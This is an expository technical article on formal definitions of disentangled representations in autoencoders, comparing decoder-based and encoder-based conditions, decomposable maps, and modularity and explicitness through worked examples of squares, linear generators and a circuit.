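# Formal definitions of disentangled representations: decomposable maps between factors and what they require of a decoder

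## What does it mean for a latent to respond to one factor?

Representation learning turns raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a more convenient list of numbers. Researchers call the list a representation, or a code, and its entries latents. A disentangled representation is, roughly, one in which each latent responds to only one of the things that vary in the data. Part of the appeal is practical, because a program that needs only size can read the latent that encodes it and skip the rest.

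Suppose the data are images of one square on a black background, and only the square's size, colour (some shade between red and blue) and position vary. These three are the source factors, the true quantities that determine an observation, written s₁, s₂ and s₃. A factor can consist of more than one number, as position does here. The generator, g, maps factors to images. Here it could be a few lines of drawing code, while for photographs it would be light, surfaces and a camera. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, and in this data set four numbers determine all of them.

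The choice of factors is partly up to us. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) gives the example of rectangles, which can be described completely by length and width or by width and diagonal. A code can be disentangled with respect to one of these pairs and not the other, so asking whether it is disentangled only makes sense once the factors are fixed.

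A learning program usually gets the images without the factors. A common tool is then the autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder, f̂, maps an image to a code, and the decoder, ĝ, maps a code back to an image. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error, the difference between an image x and its reconstruction ĝ(f̂(x)). Reconstruction is perfect when ĝ(f̂(x)) = x for every image x in the data.

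We cannot tell from reconstruction error whether an autoencoder's latents are disentangled, even when reconstruction is perfect. An autoencoder with more latents than input numbers can copy the image into the code. Making the code small does not help much. If the code is exactly size, colour and position, we can add any reversible function that mixes these values to the end of the encoder, and its inverse to the start of the decoder. The two cancel, so every reconstruction stays the same, but each latent can now depend on several factors.

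### The informal idea

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, trace the idea of a code with one feature per factor back at least to Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. The word "disentangling" came much later, and the usual reference for it is a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), *Representation Learning*. The review starts from the fact that light sources, shapes and materials interact to produce an image. Invariant features drop variation that is irrelevant to the task, but one rarely knows in advance what will be relevant, so the review recommends separating as many factors as possible while discarding very little of the information in the data. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) is a little more specific, saying that a simple transformation of the code should predict the factors, ideally one that "only depends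 on a few elements of the representation".

The one-to-one wording now often quoted appears in Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, which credits the review. They want a representation whose "single latent units are sensitive to changes in single generative factors" and relatively insensitive to the other factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, cite the same review but reverse the statement, saying that a change in one factor should lead to a change in one learned factor. These are different requirements, though they are easy to confuse.

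Definitions of disentanglement can make at least three demands on a code. *One factor per latent* means no latent changes with more than one factor. *One latent per factor* means no factor changes more than one latent. *Nothing lost* means the code determines the factors. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, list closely related intuitions under the names modularity, compactness and explicitness. The table below checks six possible codes against these demands, with the square kept in the centre so that only size (s₁) and colour (s₂) vary.

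| Code | One factor per latent | One latent per factor | Nothing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s₁, s₂) | yes | yes | yes |
| (0, 0) | yes | yes | no |
| (s₁, s₁², s₂) | yes | no | yes |
| (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂) | no | no | yes |
| s₁ + s₂ alone | no | yes | no |
| one latent holding the pair (s₁, s₂) | no | yes | yes |

The constant code (0, 0) is the simplest counterexample. Its latents don't mix factors, because they don't respond to any. Sepliarskaia and colleagues use a longer version of the code with s₁ and s₁² for their rectangles, with the length, its square, the width and its cube as latents. They also observe that in any code consisting of one number, each factor affects at most one latent, which is why the bare sum passes that column. The last row shows a problem with blocks. Position needs a two-dimensional latent, so a definition should allow latents to be blocks of numbers, often called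 slots. But then a single slot can contain every factor, and only the requirement of one factor per latent rules this out.

The phrase "one latent per factor" is ambiguous. Zhang and Sugiyama consider an encoder that copies all the factors into every slot. With two factors, size s₁ and colour s₂, each of the two slots contains the pair (s₁, s₂). One can read size from the first slot alone and colour from the second alone, so in that sense each factor has its own slot, but changing the size alters both slots.

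### Some mathematical vocabulary

The *product* of several spaces is the set of all combinations that take one entry from each. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of sizes, colours and positions, their product S₁ × S₂ × S₃ contains every combination of size, colour and position. The set S of factor settings that actually occur may be only part of this product. For example, a data set might leave out very large squares near the edge because they would stick out of the frame.

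*Composition* means applying one map after another, and ĝ∘f̂ stands for "first f̂, then ĝ". The composition f̂∘g maps factors to latents, since g draws an image from the factors and f̂ encodes it. Each code in the table is a possible f̂∘g.

A map is *injective* if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. "Nothing lost" means that f̂∘g is injective. Even the generator g may lose information. If the square can shrink to size zero, its colour leaves no trace in the image, and no encoder can recover it. A map is *surjective* if it reaches every member of its target space. The code with slots (s₁, s₁) and s₂ is not surjective onto all triples of numbers, because it repeats size in the first slot, so that slot's two entries are always equal. A map that is both injective and surjective has an *inverse*, which undoes it. A map that is injective but not surjective has an inverse only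 on its range, the set of outputs it produces.

*Continuity* means that a small enough change of input makes only a small change of output. Without this requirement, one number can encode two factors without loss. For example, if size and colour are decimals between 0 and 1, their digits can be interleaved, so that 0.123 and 0.456 become 0.142536. This code is not continuous. With colour at 0, moving size from 0.0999 to 0.1 takes the code from about 0.009 to 0.1. No continuous map can pack two continuously varying quantities into one number without loss, and standard neural networks compute continuous maps.

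Finally, the *Jacobian* of a map is a table of first-order effects. It has a row for each output and a column for each input, and every entry gives the rate at which that output changes when that input moves slightly and the others stay put. For the code (s₁, s₁², s₂) it looks like this:

| | size (s₁) | colour (s₂) |
|---|---|---|
| latent 1 | 1 | 0 |
| latent 2 | 2s₁ | 0 |
| latent 3 | 0 | 1 |

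Each row of the Jacobian has at most one non-zero entry when each latent responds to at most one factor, and each column has at most one when each factor affects at most one latent. In this example, every row meets its condition, but the size column does not. For the code (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂), the rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so every entry is non-zero. Locatello and colleagues call a representation "completely entangled" when all entries are non-zero almost everywhere. When a slot contains several numbers, we check blocks of entries instead of single entries. The Jacobian at a point describes the map only near that point, so conclusions about the whole map require further argument.

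### From factor to latent, or from latent to image

So far, we have said that a latent responds to a factor if it changes when we change the factor and encode the new image. This is a property of f̂∘g, and so of the encoder. We can also test the decoder by varying one latent while holding the others fixed, then decoding to see how the image changes. Practitioners call this a latent traversal.

In 2016, Higgins and colleagues tested one model in both directions, from factors to latents and from latents to images. Their data were 737,280 small black-and-white images of hearts, ovals and squares that differed in horizontal position, vertical position, scale and rotation. The model was a variational autoencoder with ten latents. This type of model adds noise to the code during training and pushes the codes towards a fixed simple distribution. One set of plots shows the average activity of each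 latent as position, scale or rotation varies. Another shows the images produced by sweeping each latent while the others stay fixed. The two sets agreed well. One latent tracked horizontal position, one vertical position and one scale. Rotation took two, which seemed to hold its cosine and sine, and the remaining five carried no information. The researchers called the result good though not perfect. The split rotation counts as a flaw only if a latent must be a single number rather than a block, and Bengio and colleagues had already expected some factors to need a group of numbers.

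Later work often uses both readings without comment. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) compare models of faces and chairs by showing latent traversals, which depend on the decoder, but their numerical score depends on the encoder. To compute it, they encode pairs of images that share the value of one factor, then use a simple classifier to identify which factor the pairs share from the differences between the codes.

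Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, are more careful and define the decoder and encoder directions separately. For the decoder, a latent that is supposed to carry size must meet two conditions. While it stays fixed, the size of the drawn object must never change, whatever the other latents do. When only that latent changes, nothing but size may change. Neither condition implies the other, because a latent might determine size completely but also change the object's color, or it might affect only size while a second latent affects size too. The encoder conditions are the same, with factors and latents exchanged. Testing a decoder requires a trustworthy way to read the true factors off the images it draws, whereas testing an encoder on synthetic data requires only the program that made the data, so Shu and colleagues took all their measurements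 on the encoder.

### One model, two verdicts

The choice between the two readings matters because they can disagree. Suppose a two-slot autoencoder for the centred square encodes size and colour in the first slot and colour again in the second. The decoder takes size from the first number of the first slot, ignores that slot's second number, and takes colour from the second slot. Reconstruction is perfect, and traversals look flawless because the first slot changes only size and the second only colour. But the first slot is entangled when read through the encoder, because it changes whenever the colour does.

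Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) warn in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* that a latent can correlate with a factor in the encoder yet have no causal effect on that factor when the decoder generates an image. Scores computed from the encoder alone may then penalise a model, particularly one with many latents, for correlations that don't affect its output. Leeb and colleagues knew of no existing score that took the decoder into account. They grant that the decoder is superfluous for someone who only wants to infer the factors from images, but controlling what the model generates depends on how the decoder behaves.

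The disagreement can also run the other way. Suppose the encoder writes size twice into the first slot and colour into the second. The decoder draws a square of the size given by the first number, and shifts the colour by the difference between the two size entries. That difference is zero for every code that comes from an image, so reconstruction is perfect and each slot of the encoder's output depends on one factor. Changing the first number alone, however, changes both size and colour. This test may be unfair, since no image has such a code, but a definition that excludes it has to say which codes count.

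Both examples are contrived, but the mismatch between encoder and decoder that they rely on also occurs in practice. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) found that a variational autoencoder trained in the ordinary way does not necessarily encode typical images from its own decoder consistently. We therefore cannot move freely between the readings by assuming that the encoder and decoder are inverses of each other.

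Higgins and colleagues complained in 2018 that the lack of a formal definition made it hard to evaluate new methods or measure progress. Sepliarskaia and colleagues later built a code in which each of three latents was a weighted sum of all three factors, yet it scored a perfect 1 on FactorVAE, a widely used metric. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) state their condition on the decoder, requiring the true generator to equal the learned decoder applied after a map that sends each source factor to its own learned factor. They note that the condition could be stated on the encoder instead, but when the generator is not invertible, a suitable encoder may not exist or may exist only as a discontinuous map.

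## What does the formal definition require of a decoder?

To build their condition, Matthes and colleagues first specify which maps from source factors to learned factors keep the factors apart. They then use such a map to compare a learned decoder with the true generator.

There are K source factors, and the i-th takes its values in a set Sᵢ. The set S of settings that occur is a subset of the product S₁ × … × S_K. Matthes and colleagues assume that S is open, so from any setting in S we can change all the factors a little, in any direction and independently of one another, without leaving S. X is the set of all observations g(s) for s in S. A learned code z has L slots, z₁ to z_L, and Z is the set of codes available to the decoder ĝ. For the moving square, K is 3, and L depends on how we divide the latents into slots.

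### Decomposable maps

Definition 1 concerns a map h from S to Z. The map is *partially decomposable* if we can write it with an assignment and a list of component maps. The assignment, σ, gives each source factor i a single slot σ(i), and every slot must receive at least one factor. The component map h⁽ʲ⁾ computes slot j from the factors that σ sends there and from nothing else:

h(s) = ( h⁽¹⁾(all sᵢ with σ(i) = 1), …, h⁽ᴸ⁾(all sᵢ with σ(i) = L) )

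Matthes and colleagues write σ⁻¹(j) for the set of factors that σ assigns to slot j. Several factors may share a slot, so σ need not have an inverse.

The square has size s₁, colour s₂ and position s₃. With a two-slot code, we can assign size and colour to slot 1 and position to slot 2, so that σ(1) = σ(2) = 1 and σ(3) = 2. Then h(s) = ((s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂), s₃) is partially decomposable, because it mixes size and colour only within the slot they share. The map ((s₁, s₂), (s₃, s₁)) is not partially decomposable, because size affects both slots.

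When K = L, the map is *fully decomposable*, or just decomposable. Each slot must then receive exactly one factor, because no slot can be empty, so σ is a permutation of the factors. L cannot exceed K, because some slot would then have no factor. The definition therefore applies to a model with ten latents and three factors only if we group its latents into at most three slots. Latents that never change can go in any slot as constant entries.

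On its own, Definition 1 does not require a component map to preserve anything, so the map that sends every setting of the square to (0, 0, 0) is fully decomposable. The second definition rules out such maps.

### The condition on the decoder

A decoder ĝ is *disentangled* with respect to a generator g if g = ĝ∘h for some decomposable map h (Definition 2). The decoder is *partially disentangled* if h is only partially decomposable.

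We can draw the image for a setting directly with g, or we can translate the setting into a code with h and decode it with ĝ. The equation requires both routes to give the same image for every setting in S. When they do, mathematicians say that g factors through ĝ. In the example of the square, h might replace side length with area, reverse the colour scale and put position first. The decoder would then have to draw the same image as g from the position, area and reversed colour value.

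If two settings s and s′ differ only in size, then h(s) and h(s′) differ only in slot σ(1), and the decoder maps these two codes to g(s) and g(s′). So changing only that slot can reproduce the effect of any resizing of the square on the image exactly.

The definition requires only that a suitable h exist, not that anyone compute it. The condition doesn't involve the encoder, the training procedure, or any probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether most large squares in the data are blue. Requiring only existence makes failure harder to prove, because we have to rule out every decomposable h and not just the obvious one, though in the linear case there is only one candidate.

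### A linear example

Matthes and colleagues study a training penalty using a generator small enough that we can check the definition by hand. It maps two source factors, both numbers, to an observation of five numbers, which we can think of as pixels. The generator is g(s) = As, where the matrix A has rows (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 1), so g(s) = (s₁, s₁, s₁ + s₂, s₂, s₂). The first factor controls the first two pixels, the second controls the last two, and both affect the middle one.

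Let the learned decoder be ĝ(z) = ABz, where B is an invertible 2×2 matrix. This decoder mixes the latents with B and then applies g. The condition g = ĝ∘h requires As = ABh(s) for every s. Since we can read s₁ off the first pixel and s₂ off the last, A maps different settings to different observations, so we can cancel it. This leaves s = Bh(s), so h(s) = B⁻¹s. The decoder is therefore disentangled exactly when B⁻¹ is decomposable.

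The table shows the same change under three choices of B. The first factor rises from 1 to 3 while the second stays at 2, so the observation changes from (1, 1, 3, 2, 2) to (3, 3, 5, 2, 2).

| B | h(s) | Code before | Code after | Disentangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diagonal, with entries 2 and ½ | (s₁/2, 2s₂) | (0.5, 4) | (1.5, 4) | yes |
| swap of the two latents | (s₂, s₁) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | yes |
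| rotation by 45 degrees | ((s₁ + s₂)/√2, (s₂ − s₁)/√2) | (2.12, 0.71) | (3.54, −0.71) | no |

With the diagonal matrix, only the first latent changes, and it changes by half as much as the factor. With the swap, only the second latent changes, so σ exchanges 1 and 2. With the rotation, both latents change. The rotated decoder also mixes the factors, since raising its first latent by 1 adds (0.71, 0.71, 1.41, 0.71, 0.71) to the observation, which changes every pixel. In the diagonal case, the same step adds (2, 2, 2, 0, 0), which is the effect of raising s₁ by 2.

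All three decoders allow perfect reconstruction because the encoder can undo B. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same construction, with an arbitrary invertible matrix, as its counterexample for linear decoders.

In general, B satisfies Definition 2 if each of its rows and columns has exactly one non-zero entry. A 90-degree rotation therefore satisfies it, since it gives h(s) = (s₂, −s₁). Rotations by 1 degree and by 45 degrees both fail, and the definition does not measure how far each is from disentanglement.

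### What follows from the condition

The decoder must be able to produce every true observation, because the image g(s) equals ĝ(h(s)) for each setting s. A decoder that cannot produce very small squares is not disentangled with respect to g, however cleanly its latents separate the squares it can produce. It could still be disentangled with respect to a generator restricted to larger squares. Trained networks never reproduce g exactly, so they can only approximately satisfy the definition.

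The condition also excludes a constant h unless g is constant too, because a decoder that receives the same code for every setting produces only one image. The same argument applies to each factor separately. If changing the colour alters the image in some setting, the colour slot must change with it, because otherwise ĝ(h(s)) would stay the same while g(s) changed. By contrast, a constant encoder can satisfy the encoder version of the definition.

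If g is injective, so is h. Suppose h maps two settings s and s′ to the same code. The decoder then produces the same image for both, so g(s) = g(s′), and s = s′ because g is injective. More generally, h can map two settings to the same code only if g maps them to the same image. The definition therefore doesn't need a separate requirement that h lose no information, because this follows from requiring the decoder to produce the right images.

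We can now ask which of the six codes for the centred square could serve as h when the images determine size and colour.

- The code (s₁, s₂) qualifies.
- The constant code (0, 0) and the bare sum s₁ + s₂ do not, since they lose information.
- The code (s₁, s₁², s₂) has too many slots if each number is a slot of its own, but it qualifies once we group the first two numbers.
- The code (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂) fails as a pair of slots.
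- The single slot that holds the pair (s₁, s₂) qualifies only for partial disentanglement.

Partial disentanglement can be a weak requirement. When L = 1, σ assigns all the factors to one slot, so every map from S to Z is partially decomposable. If the decoder's outputs include all of X, we can then satisfy g = ĝ∘h by defining h(s) as any code that decodes to g(s). Any autoencoder with perfect reconstruction therefore passes this test, including the 45-degree rotation. With more slots, the condition rules out some decoders, but how strict it is depends on how σ groups the factors. A two-slot decoder for ten factors could isolate one factor and leave the other nine entangled, or it could separate them into two groups of five, so a report of partial disentanglement is hard to interpret without σ.

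### What the definition leaves free

Order and units are free, as the square showed, and so are the coordinates inside a slot. Lachapelle and colleagues give the example of two balls moving in a plane, with one slot for each ball. Their definition, like Definition 2, requires the slots to separate the balls, but each slot can describe its ball's position along any pair of axes.

Definition 2 does not require h to be continuous, so it allows some strange decoders. In 1890 Giuseppe Peano described a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square. A decoder could use such a curve to turn a single number into a two-dimensional position, and h could map each position to a number at which the curve reaches it. This decoder is continuous and satisfies the definition, although its position slot holds only one number and varying that number over a short range moves the drawn square all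 over the frame. Differentiable decoders cannot do this, because a differentiable curve has zero area and so cannot fill a square. Matthes and colleagues exclude such cases when they prove guarantees, by assuming that g and ĝ are smooth and have smooth inverses near every point.

A bigger gap is that Definition 2 doesn't constrain the decoder on codes outside h(S), the set of codes that h produces. The earlier decoder, which shifts the colour by the difference between two copies of the size, therefore counts as disentangled. The map h(s) = ((s₁, s₁), s₂) is decomposable, and the two copies are equal in every code it produces, so the decoder never shifts the colour on those codes.

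We can strip the pictures out of this example by letting the observation be the pair of factors itself. The generator is then the identity, g(s) = s, and the decoder is

ĝ((a, b), c) = (a, c + a − b).

With the same h, ĝ(h(s)) = (s₁, s₂ + s₁ − s₁) = (s₁, s₂), as the definition requires. But if we take the code ((1, 1), 0), which decodes to (1, 0), and raise only a from 1 to 2, the output becomes (2, 1), so a change within one slot changes both factors. The new code is ((2, 1), 0), which h cannot produce from any setting of the source factors because a and b differ.

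Matthes and colleagues explain that, under their definition, varying one learned factor changes the decoded observation exactly as varying the corresponding source factors would. This is true of moves that come from a change in a source factor, such as the move from ((1, 1), 0) to ((2, 2), 0), but not of every move a user could make with a slider. In their definition, ĝ takes its values in X, so a code outside h(S) must still decode to some true observation, but nothing determines which one. A trained network may decode such a code to something that is not a true observation at all.

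The definition is probably too lenient for someone who wants to generate images by adjusting latents freely, since a latent traversal can leave h(S) without warning and show factors changing together. In its defence, g defines no correct output for a code that corresponds to no setting, so a stricter definition would have to specify what the decoder should do with such codes. The simplest fix is to remove them from Z, which in the example leaves only codes with a = b.

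### When the relation runs both ways

The same example shows that ĝ can be disentangled with respect to g without the reverse being true. If ĝ is the true generator, with factors (a, b) and c, and the identity g is the learned decoder, then disentanglement requires a decomposable map k with ĝ = g∘k. Since g is the identity, k must equal ĝ, whose second output, c + a − b, depends on both factors. So k is not decomposable, and g is not disentangled with respect to ĝ. The two directions differ because every code in Z is now a setting of the source factors, including the codes that h never reached.

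If we want to regard g and ĝ as two versions of the same generative model, the relation "is disentangled with respect to" should be an equivalence relation, meaning reflexive, transitive and symmetric. It is reflexive because every generator is disentangled with respect to itself, with the identity map as h. It is transitive because composing two decomposable maps gives another decomposable map. Symmetry needs extra assumptions, and it is impossible for partial disentanglement with fewer slots (L) than factors (K), because the reverse map would have to give each of the K factors at least one of only L slots.

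Matthes and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that full disentanglement is an equivalence relation under two assumptions. First, all the generators and decoders being compared are homeomorphisms (continuous maps with continuous inverses) onto the same observation space. Second, their domains are open subsets of products of K factors in which every (K − 1)-slice is path-connected. A (K − 1)-slice is the set of points in the domain that share a fixed value of one factor, and it is path-connected if a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points.

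Suppose that ĝ is disentangled with respect to g. Since ĝ has an inverse, h equals ĝ⁻¹∘g, which is also a homeomorphism. We need to show that h⁻¹ is decomposable, so that each source factor depends on only one slot.

1. Take slot i and the source factor j that feeds it. Near any given value of factor j, the component map h⁽ⁱ⁾ must send different values to different outputs. If it did not, we could change factor j slightly, leave the others alone, and obtain two settings with the same code.
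2. Now take two codes that agree in slot i. They lie in the same slice, so a path joins them along which slot i stays fixed. The inverse of h turns this into a path of source settings.
3. Along that second path, factor j moves continuously while h⁽ⁱ⁾ of it stays constant. By step 1 factor j cannot move at all, so it has the same value at both ends. It depends only on slot i.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on the slice assumption. Suppose the data contain two groups of centred squares. Small squares are reddish, with size and colour values between 0 and 1. Large squares are bluish, with both values between 2 and 3. Let the first slot contain the size for small squares and the size minus 2 for large ones. Let the second slot contain the colour value. Each slot depends on one factor, and no two different squares share a code. A decoder that inverts this code is disentangled by Definition 2, but it must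 use the colour slot to decide whether to add 2 to the size. For example, the code (0.5, 0.6) gives a reddish square of size 0.5, and changing only the second slot to 2.6 gives a bluish square of size 2.5.

Both codes belong to h(S) this time, so removing unused codes would not help. The maps have continuous inverses, but the slice condition fails. When the first slot is fixed at 0.5, the second can take values in two separate intervals, with no path between them.

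Proposition 1 does not require the slice condition, but it covers only local disentanglement, in which the equation has to hold near each point. It applies to surjective local homeomorphisms, which are continuous maps that reach all of the observation space and have a continuous inverse near every point, but not necessarily a global one. This excludes the decoder ĝ((a, b), c), because it maps three numbers to two.

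This proposition assumes reflexivity, which held automatically before. The local definition requires a decomposable map from setting to code for every pair that gives the same observation. Suppose a generator produces the same images from two separate regions of S, with the factors rotated by 45 degrees in the second. The map from the first region to the second mixes the factors, so the generator is not locally disentangled even with respect to itself. It still satisfies Definition 2 with respect to itself, because h can be the identity.

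### From learned factors to true ones

Lachapelle and colleagues had already defined disentanglement through the decoder in 2023, but with a map in the opposite direction. In the notation used here, their map is v = g⁻¹∘ĝ, which decodes a code and returns the true factors of the resulting image. They call a decoder disentangled if, under v, each block of true factors depends on a single learned block. In the linear example, v is the inverse of h, so v(z) = Bz.

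Their condition also applies to a different set of codes, those that the encoder produces on the training data, and v must be a smooth map with a smooth inverse between those codes and the true settings. The learned code therefore needs as many dimensions as the true one, which excludes the code that contains size twice. The definitions can disagree even when the dimensions match. In the example with two groups of squares, h is decomposable but v is not, because the true size depends on both slots. If the slices are path-connected on both sides and g and ĝ are homeomorphisms, then by the argument for Proposition 2, the direction of the map makes no difference.

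*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) calls v the *entanglement map*. The paper summarises it in an *entanglement graph*, which has an arrow from a latent to a true factor if v's value for that factor depends on the latent. For a differentiable v, a missing arrow means the corresponding entry of the Jacobian is zero everywhere. In the linear example, the arrows match the non-zero entries of B, so the diagonal matrix gives two arrows and the 45-degree rotation gives four.

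In the 2026 paper, complete disentanglement requires a graph that pairs each latent with one factor. The paper's models also describe how factors change over time and which factors influence others, so these descriptions must match too when the latents are reordered according to that pairing.

The 2026 paper also uses the term partial disentanglement, but to mean that the graph lies strictly between a one-to-one pairing and the full set of arrows. For example, in v(z) = (z₁, z₁ + z₂), the first latent affects both factors but the second affects only s₂. This is partially disentangled for Lachapelle and colleagues because one arrow is missing. Matthes and colleagues allow mixing only within separate groups. Under their definition, the corresponding h(s) = (s₁, s₂ − s₁) is not decomposable into two slots because s₁ affects both, and putting everything into one slot makes the condition trivial.

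Between these extremes, the pattern of arrows can also depend on the direction of the map. If v(z) = (z₁ + z₂, z₂ + z₃, z₃), the first true factor does not depend on the third latent. But in the inverse, h(s) = (s₁ − s₂ + s₃, s₂ − s₃, s₃), the first latent does depend on the third factor. We therefore need to know which map a graph describes to say which variables remain entangled.

The most important difference from Definition 2 is that v contains g⁻¹. Both papers by Lachapelle and colleagues assume a generator with a smooth inverse on its range, and both acknowledge that real scenes can violate this. The 2023 paper gives the example of images of two indistinguishable objects, and the 2026 paper describes a ball that could be hidden behind either a tree or a robot.

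*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) had already reversed the direction of the map. Its condition has the form g = ĝ∘h, where h maps true factors to learned ones slot by slot, but it still requires g and every component of h to have smooth inverses. Matthes and colleagues drop that requirement from the definition itself. When the square shrinks to size zero, v has no colour to return, but g = ĝ∘h still makes sense, and a decoder identical to g satisfies it with h as the identity.

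## What does the encoder version require, and when do the two agree?

Matthes and colleagues give the encoder version of their definition only in passing. An encoder f̂ is disentangled if f̂∘g = h for some decomposable map h, which means that each slot of the encoder's output must depend on one source factor of its own.

The word "some" matters less for the encoder than for the decoder, because f̂∘g is a particular map that we can evaluate at any setting of the factors, whereas we have to look for a suitable h in g = ĝ∘h. We can therefore refute the encoder condition with one pair of images. If two squares differ only in colour but their codes differ in two slots, then colour affects both slots and the encoder is entangled.

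The condition doesn't require the slots to carry any information, so the constant encoder satisfies it. One repair is to allow only invertible maps as h. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this kind, in which the encoder identifies the factors "up to" a chosen class of maps if f̂∘g belongs to that class. The paper's running example is a circuit whose four factors are the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. The code (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) identifies the factors up to order and scale. The code (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) identifies them up to an invertible function of each. A code that multiplies the vector of factors by an invertible matrix identifies them up to a linear map. Every latent may then mix every factor, so a theorem that establishes identification "up to a linear map" does not guarantee disentanglement.

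These classes assume as many latents as factors. When there are more latents, Joshi and colleagues require only that some of them recover the factors. By that standard, the code (s₁, s₂, s₁ + s₂) identifies both factors, because its first two entries are the factors. It is not disentangled in the sense of f̂∘g = h, because the third entry mixes the factors and must be assigned to one of the slots.

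### Modularity and explicitness

The other repair is to keep the condition and add a separate requirement that nothing is lost. Zhang and Sugiyama do this in their category-theoretical paper. They assume that every combination of the N factors is possible, that the code has N slots, and that we know in advance which slot should go with which factor. An encoder is *modular* if f̂∘g applies a separate function to each factor:

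(s₁, …, s_N) ↦ (m₁(s₁), …, m_N(s_N))

This is the encoder condition with the assignment σ already chosen. An encoder is *explicit* if there is a map r from codes back to factors such that r(f̂(g(s))) = s for every setting s.

They call r the "decoder", which can be confusing because r outputs factors, while the decoder ĝ of an autoencoder outputs observations. Calling r a *readout* is safer.

*Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) gives an example with two factors, each 0 or 1. One encoder sends the settings (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) to the codes (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8). The four codes differ, so we can recover the factors and the encoder is explicit. But changing only the second factor, from (0, 0) to (0, 1), moves the first latent from 1 to 3, so the encoder is not modular. A modular encoder must produce codes of the form (a, c), (a, d), (b, c) and (b,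 d). It is also explicit when a differs from b and c differs from d.

We can test for modularity without guessing the functions mᵢ. We fix the other factors, vary factor i, and list the values of slot i. The encoder is modular if, for each i, this list is the same whichever values we fixed. In the example, the first latent goes from 1 to 5 when the second factor is 0 and from 3 to 7 when it is 1, so the encoder is not modular.

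Zhang and Sugiyama reject requiring f̂ to be the inverse of g, although that would be a more obvious way to say that nothing is lost. They do so because the codes would then have to be the factors themselves, in the same units, and the factors are often available only during evaluation. An explicit encoder can use any units.

Explicitness requires g to be injective, since no readout can return two different settings from one image. Zhang and Sugiyama assume injectivity from the start, on the grounds that a model should not fail a definition just because someone chose the wrong factors. That seems right for a disc whose "rotation angle" no image shows, since the angle should not have been listed as a factor. It is less convincing for the colour of a square that can shrink to nothing, because colour is a good factor at every other size.

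### Four codes that go wrong

Zhang and Sugiyama use four examples to show why both requirements are necessary and what they still allow. In the table below, the square's size s₁ stays at 5 while its colour s₂ changes from 0 to 5. The rotation maps (s₁, s₂) to (0.6s₁ − 0.8s₂, 0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂). The last column shows whether we can read each factor from its own slot alone.

| Code | At (5, 0) | At (5, 5) | Modular | Explicit | Slot-by-slot readout |
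|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | yes | no | no |
| Rotation | (3, 4) | (−1, 7) | no | yes | no |
| Duplicate | ((5, 0), (5, 0)) | ((5, 5), (5, 5)) | no | yes | yes |
| Redundancy | ((5, 5), 0) | ((5, 5), 5) | yes | yes | yes |

The duplicate code described earlier copies every factor into every slot. Its slot-by-slot readout is useful because a program that needs only the size can discard the colour slot, but the code is still entangled.

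Zhang and Sugiyama consider fixing this by adding the condition that no readout may recover factor j from slot i when i and j differ. They dislike this fix because it is hard to verify that no such readout exists. The condition also allows a slot to contain partial information about another factor. Suppose the first slot contains the size and one extra bit, which records whether the square is more red than blue, and the second slot contains the colour. This code has a slot-by-slot readout, and it satisfies the added condition because we can't recover the exact colour from one bit. But the first slot changes with the colour, so modularity, which forbids any dependence on another factor, rules the code out.

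They also prove that an encoder which is modular and explicit always has a slot-by-slot readout. If m₁ gave two different sizes the same value, we could combine both sizes with the same colour to get two different squares with the same code, so the encoder would not be explicit. Each mᵢ is therefore injective, and we can invert each one separately.

The proof depends on being able to combine both sizes with the same colour. The circuit of Joshi and colleagues doesn't allow such free combinations. Temperature determines resistance, and Ohm's law V = IR then determines the voltage, so only two of the four factors can vary freely. Say the resistance is 10 ohms at 20 degrees and rises by 0.4 per cent of that value per degree. The code (T, 0, I, 0) is modular, since each slot depends on at most its own factor. It is also explicit, since we can work out from (45, 0, 2, 0), for example, that the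 resistance is 11 ohms and the voltage 22 volts. But we can't read the voltage from the fourth slot, which is always zero. Zhang and Sugiyama exclude this case by assuming that all combinations of factors occur, and Matthes and colleagues do so by assuming that S is open, so that every factor can change a little by itself.

The redundancy code passes both tests, but some of its codes, such as ((5, 4), 0), correspond to no square. Zhang and Sugiyama call such codes meaningless and say that nobody should decode them. For anyone who wants to move freely through the code space, they suggest also requiring f̂∘g to be surjective, so that every code comes from some setting. This has the same effect as removing the unused codes from Z, the fix suggested earlier for the decoder definition.

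They consider a block (a slot with several numbers) "more or less harmless", and for a factor that goes round in a circle, such as a rotation angle, two numbers may be better than one because the code can then be continuous. In defining explicitness, *Enriching Disentanglement* treats "injective" and "has a readout" as the same property, which is correct for arbitrary functions, but the two can differ if the readout must also be continuous. For example, taking the cosine and sine of an angle sends different angles to different points on a circle in the plane. But by a standard theorem of topology, no continuous map from the whole plane to angles gives the right angle at every point of the circle. A continuous readout does exist if we define it only on the circle, that is, on the codes the encoder produces.

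### Invertibility within each slot

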